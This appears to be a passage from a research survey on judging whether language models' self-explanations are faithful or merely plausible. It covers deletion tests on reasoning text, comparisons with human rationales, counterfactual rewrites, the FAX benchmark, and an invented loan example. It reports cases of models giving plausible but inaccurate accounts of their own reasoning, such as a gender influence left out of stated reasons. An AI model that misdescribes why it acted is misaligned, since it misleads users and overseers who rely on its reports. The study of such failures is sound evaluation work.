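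In another example, a shopper buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. DeepSeek-R1 worked out a total of $64 and then wrote, "Wait, is that right?" Most readers who agreed on an answer thought that the calculation of the reduced price had prompted this, but the influential sentence was the first one, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model went straight to stating the total. It is surprising that the opening words affected whether the model paused to check its work, but they don't explain how it got $64, since it had already written that figure before the pause.

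The test can also miss a sentence that mattered. In a third problem, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and the target sentence multiplied 4 by 20. Readers most often chose the sentence that first gave the factor of four. The multiplication clearly needed that fact, but the test counted their choice as wrong because the model had repeated the fact just before the target, so deleting the first mention changed nothing. The test's right answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep". Deleting that sentence changed what the model wrote next, even though the number still appeared elsewhere in the model's text and in the problem.

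Always choosing the most likely word also makes small effects look large. Suppose two continuations have probabilities of 51% and 49%, and a deletion reverses them. The model then always writes the other continuation, although each probability has changed by only two percentage points. Repeated sampling would show the size of the change.

Levy and colleagues argue that readers need to recognise these links between sentences to understand how a model reached its answer, so readers who miss them will draw false conclusions. This argument works for beliefs about the order of events in the text, such as why the model stopped to double-check. It is weaker for the belief that the model multiplied three numbers, because a reader can be right about that without knowing that "Hmm" made a difference. The study is good evidence that people can't tell which sentence in a reasoning text prompted which,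 but it doesn't show that they are usually wrong about why the model gave its answer.

Researchers could test that belief by deleting every sentence that states a certain fact, letting the model finish many times, and asking readers which deletion would change the answer. The problems would need to be harder, because a model that can solve a problem without writing anything down may reach the same answer whatever researchers delete.

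Tools that map the structure of a reasoning text have a related limit, because they show which sentences logically support a conclusion, not which ones influenced the model. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users for *When the Chain Breaks*, and four reported that they couldn't trace conclusions to premises when the text backtracked. The researchers' tool draws these connections, which can help users find mistakes, but it relies on a language model to infer which premises support each step.

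### The words a person would have marked

Researchers can also measure a self-explanation's plausibility by how closely it agrees with a human rationale, the words a person marks as the reasons for a label. To test the same explanation for faithfulness, they hide the words the model named and see whether its answer changes.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, tested four small and mid-sized models from the Llama and Mistral families. The models rated sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and looked for signs of forced labour in news articles. When a model gave the right answer, the researchers asked it which words supported that answer. They also applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the score of the model's answer and passes it back through the layers, dividing it among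 the input words.

For English film reviews, three of the four models agreed moderately with people (kappa 0.53 to 0.60), while Mixtral agreed less (0.32 to 0.35). LRP had little or no agreement with people. On the news articles, agreement between models and people ranged from 0.06 to 0.44, depending on the model and which sign of forced labour was being identified.

The models needed help to produce these results. Without a word limit, they named about 80% of the words in a review, while people had marked about 30%. Brandl and Eberle therefore told the models the maximum number of words to name for each sentence, based on how many words people had marked in it. Someone asking a chatbot for its reasons would not normally supply such a limit.

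When Brandl and Eberle hid the chosen words, the probability of the model's answer fell by similar amounts whether the model, LRP or people had chosen them. The researchers conclude that self-explanations are good explanations for text classification, since they look more reasonable than LRP's explanations and are about as faithful.

However, the people who marked the words had never seen these models. If their choices pass the test as well as a model's own, a model could pass by naming the words that people usually consider important, without using any information about its own computation. The test also covers only correct answers. A model that correctly calls a review positive has probably relied on much the same words as a person would. When it gets the review wrong, the basis for its answer may be stranger, and a user has more need to know it.

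Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, draw this less favourable conclusion from similar results. They had three small models classify 200 official food recalls by type of hazard and 200 excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. In one excerpt, the reviewer sees hints that a film could be fun but says they are only hints. Llama 3 8B classified the excerpt as negative and named "Alas, these are only hints" as the most important phrase.

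In both tasks, the phrases that models named matched the phrases people had marked more closely than those picked out by other explanation methods. The researchers then hid parts of each text in steps of 20%, starting with either the most or the least important words. If a ranking is faithful, the answer should change early when the most important words are hidden first, and late when the least important are. The models' phrases did well on this test, but so did the phrases people had marked. Randl and colleagues argue that self-explanations are faithful because they imitate human judgement.

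They also compared the self-explanations with methods that use a model's internal activity, such as gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input word. The self-explanations correlated with one of these methods in all three models for food recalls, but with none for film reviews. In a food recall, one or two words such as "salmonella" are enough to determine the answer, so a person, a model's self-explanation and a gradient can all pick them out independently. Opinions in a film review are spread over many words, and the methods gave different results.

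The two groups therefore agree about the deletion tests but disagree about what those tests prove. Randl and colleagues also rely partly on the lack of correlation with gradients, which is not conclusive either. They acknowledge that gradient methods often give weight to punctuation, which a model needs to process a sentence but nobody would cite as a reason for calling a film bad. A self-explanation that omits punctuation may still be a fair summary.

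Neither study can show whether a model's explanations come from self-knowledge or imitation, because both use tasks where a model's reasons probably resemble a person's. Researchers can distinguish the two only where they should lead to different explanations. Two such cases are the nursing question, where gender influenced GPT-3.5 more than its stated reasons indicated, and the invented decision-makers with random preferences.

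### Asking the model to change its own answer

Randl and colleagues (2024) also asked the models for counterfactuals. Each model had to change a text as little as possible so that it would classify the new version differently, and the researchers then checked whether it did. After classifying the review as negative, Llama replaced the last sentence with "And indeed, these are more than just hints." The table shows how often such rewrites changed a model's answer.

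| Model | Food recalls | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma 7B | 41% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29% | 94% |

With food recalls, the models usually found the right word but changed it in a useless way. The Gemma models put "salmonella" in bold, and Llama replaced it with "E. coli", which is also a biological hazard. The prompt did not specify which hazard to switch to, and the researchers suspect that a more precise prompt would help.

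Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, extended the work to models with up to 70 billion parameters and a third task. They again found that self-explanations largely matched human judgement but didn't fully reflect the model's decision process, and that counterfactuals didn't always change the answer. They propose generating several varied counterfactuals and keeping one that works, and give a formula for how many attempts this takes. In their experiments, the method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP.

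A simplified calculation shows why this can work. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Llama's 29% success rate on food recalls, nine tries would give 1 − 0.71⁹ ≈ 95%. Real texts differ in difficulty, so some would need many more tries.

Passing the check guarantees that a counterfactual is true of the model, no matter who wrote it or whether the model has any self-knowledge. That may be enough for a user who only wants to know what would change a decision.

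How much of the text the model changed also matters. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tend to offer counterfactuals that work but change far more than necessary. A bank could truthfully tell any rejected applicant that it would approve someone with ten times the income, but that wouldn't help the applicant. Asking models to predict their own answer while they worked on the rewrite didn't significantly improve their performance. In the 2024 results, Gemma 7B and Llama had similarly high success rates with film reviews, but Llama's successful rewrites stayed closer to the original (a similarity of 0.85 against 0.67, where 1 means identical).

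How researchers run the check can also change the result. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) reports that a model's answer to its own counterfactual depended significantly on whether the original answer and the instructions for the rewrite were still in the conversation. If the conversation still contains an instruction to write a positive review, for example, the model may call the review positive because of that instruction. Checking the rewrite in a new conversation avoids this problem.

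### A prompt that improves only the appearance

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, scored both sides of the same counterfactuals. They tested ten Llama and Qwen models with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and on pairs of sentences where the model had to judge how one relates to the other. Faithfulness was the share of rewrites that changed the model's answer. For agreement with people, they used

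precision = edits inside the words people had marked / all edits.

If a model makes ten edits and seven of them fall inside the marked words, its precision is 0.7.

Larger models tended to have a higher share of successful rewrites (correlation with size 0.87) and higher precision (0.78). The share of successful rewrites rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. These results support the view that plausibility and faithfulness can rise together across models.

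In one version of the prompt, Kalyvas and colleagues had the model name the key words behind its answer before editing them. Its edits became smaller and matched the human rationales better, but they changed its answer less often. The researchers conclude that the extra step made the explanations look better without making them more faithful, though in the abstract they claim only that it did not consistently improve faithfulness. Someone who chose a prompt by comparing explanations with human rationales could therefore pick one that does not make the explanations more faithful.

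### Turning an explanation into predictions

Human rationales exist only for tasks that people have annotated. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, developed a benchmark that doesn't need them. It tests conversational explainers in which a language model chooses the explanation methods. The models being explained play Crafter, a computer game about gathering resources, making tools and surviving. The researchers used different rewards to train three players, one that seeks diamonds, one that hoards items and one that avoids attacking monsters.

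The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a player, a situation in the game and a question from a user. The questions ask why the player did something, what it would do if something changed, when it would act differently, or what it plans to do. Scoring an explanation takes three steps:

1. A language model reads the explanation and derives five predictions from it. Each consists of a claim, a change to the game and the action that the player should then take.
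2. The researchers' system makes each change and runs the player.
3. The faithfulness score is the share of predictions that match what the player did.

Suppose an explainer claims that a player made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. If the claim is true, removing the iron from the scene should change what the player does. If the player still makes the pickaxe, the prediction fails.

A language model writes the predictions, but they count as correct only if they match the player's behaviour. An LLM judge separately scores how informative, relevant and fluent the explanation is. The table shows the averages, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

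| Explainer | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of explanation methods | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Language model without explanation methods | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Language model with explanation methods | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The same, after reconsidering its draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| The same, after testing its draft (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

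Without explanation methods, the language model had no way to examine the player, yet the judge found its explanations informative and almost perfectly relevant. Adding methods such as SHAP hardly improved faithfulness, which rose only with FAX, the researchers' own system. FAX checks the claims in its draft by changing the game and running the player, then removes or rewrites those that fail. Telling the language model to reconsider its draft without such checks had almost no effect.

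The comparison somewhat favours FAX, because FAX checks its claims in much the same way as the benchmark scores them and can drop those that no longer hold when the game is changed. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare FAX with an explainer that could query the player as often but without targeting specific claims. The tests also differ between explanations, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests than one that describes a whole strategy. The score of 0.46 is useful for ranking explainers, but it doesn't mean that 46% of the statements were true.

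Crafter also has an advantage over the loan and diabetes data used in many earlier studies. In one scenario, two players take the same action in the same situation for different reasons, much as in the argument about swapping the system behind an explanation. Readers can't tell the two players apart using only general knowledge of the game.

On familiar data, an explainer can score well by using general knowledge of the subject, without any information about the model. The researchers ran a similar test with classifiers for diabetes, credit risk and criminal reoffending, where guessing would score 0.50. The language model without explanation methods scored 0.74, more than FAX (0.70) or TalkToModel (0.65). It could use the general knowledge that high glucose suggests diabetes, a pattern the classifier had also learned. When the researchers removed the most important feature from each dataset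 and retrained the classifiers, the language model's score fell to 0.60 according to their table, or 0.68 according to their text, while FAX stayed at about 0.71.

The usability scores in this benchmark came only from an LLM judge. No people took part, so we don't know whether FAX would help users predict the players better. SimXAI's evaluation did involve real users, but it didn't test whether the explanation methods were faithful.

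### Explanations in the middle of a conversation

All these designs evaluate an explanation outside its conversation. Mathur and Desai argue that evaluations should include the conversation, because the same explanation can affect people differently after a frustrating exchange than on its own. They would add measures from research on conversational interfaces, such as whether users find the system likeable, empathetic and responsive, and would also assess whether users' trust is appropriate. Their paper calls for such methods but contains no experiment.

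The example of David's weekend trip shows why empathy and responsiveness are not enough. David is happy with the travel assistant's reasons and asks nothing further, so an evaluation of the conversation would probably score it highly even if those reasons were not the real ones.

Researchers could also test the explanation by removing the mention of the child from David's earlier message, leaving everything else in place, and having the assistant make its recommendation 50 times. If it recommends family parks as often as before, the child was probably not the reason. But later messages may depend on the one they changed. If David has since asked about playgrounds, the conversation still contains evidence of the child. If the researchers remove that question too, they are testing a different conversation. Short conversations with few references to earlier messages would be the easiest place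 to start.

### An illustration: two explanations, five measurements

The following example, which uses invented numbers, combines these methods in one evaluation. Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide loan applications and wants to choose between two styles of explanation. Style A gives a short, friendly argument for the decision. Style B lists the factors that affected the decision, including awkward ones such as the postcode.

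The model first decides 100 old applications whose outcomes the bank knows. It writes explanations in both styles only afterwards, because asking for reasons may change a decision, as *From Plausible to Actionable* points out. The researchers then change each factor in each application and run the model 50 times to see which factors influenced its decision.

One group of loan officers sees the model's decisions with explanations in style A, another with explanations in style B, and a third without explanations. All three groups accept or override each decision, predict what the model would decide about a changed application, and state how confident they are. The two groups that saw explanations rate them at the end, so that the rating can't affect their other answers.

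| Measurement | No explanation | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (1–7) | | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Confidence in predictions (1–5) | 3.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 66% | 76% |
| Right decisions accepted | 72% | 86% | 80% |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 52% | 70% | 44% |
| Influential factors that the explanation names | | 60% | 70% |
| Other factors that the explanation names | | 30% | 20% |

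The intervention score is the second-to-last row minus the last row, which gives 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 for style A and 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 for style B. The score is 0 if an explanation names influential factors as often as other factors, and 1 if it names all the influential factors and nothing else.

The officers prefer style A, and it makes them much more confident, but it hardly improves their predictions. This is why the evaluation records confidence and accuracy separately, as Hong and Roth did. Style A also leads the officers to accept more decisions of both kinds. Style B is more faithful, improves their predictions, and helps them catch mistakes.

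Suppose the bank wants a single score, so it converts every measurement to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them. For reliance, it averages the share of right decisions accepted and the share of wrong decisions rejected, which gives (0.86 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.58 for style A and (0.80 + 0.56) / 2 = 0.68 for style B.

| Measurement, from 0 to 1 | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.80 | 0.60 |
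| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Prediction accuracy | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Reliance | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Intervention score | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The two styles tie on average because Style A is more pleasant to read and makes people more confident, which offsets its lower faithfulness, worse predictions and poorer reliance. The average counts the extra confidence as a benefit, although confidence without accuracy is a fault.

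Changing the weights could break the tie in favor of either style. If rating and confidence count double, style A wins 0.68 to 0.62. If the intervention score counts double, style B wins 0.61 to 0.57. Someone who saw only the final scores would not know that the choice of weights decided the result.

Every explanation has its own rating and its own intervention score, so the researchers can check within each style whether the explanations officers rate highest are also more faithful. If they aren't, the bank can't use ratings to spot explanations that misdescribe the model's decisions.

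The bank could instead set a minimum intervention score and use ratings only to choose among the styles that reach it. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the actual reasons, so style A might not reach the minimum, however much the officers liked it. The right minimum depends on how much a wrong reason would harm the applicant, which can't be determined by averaging the five measurements.
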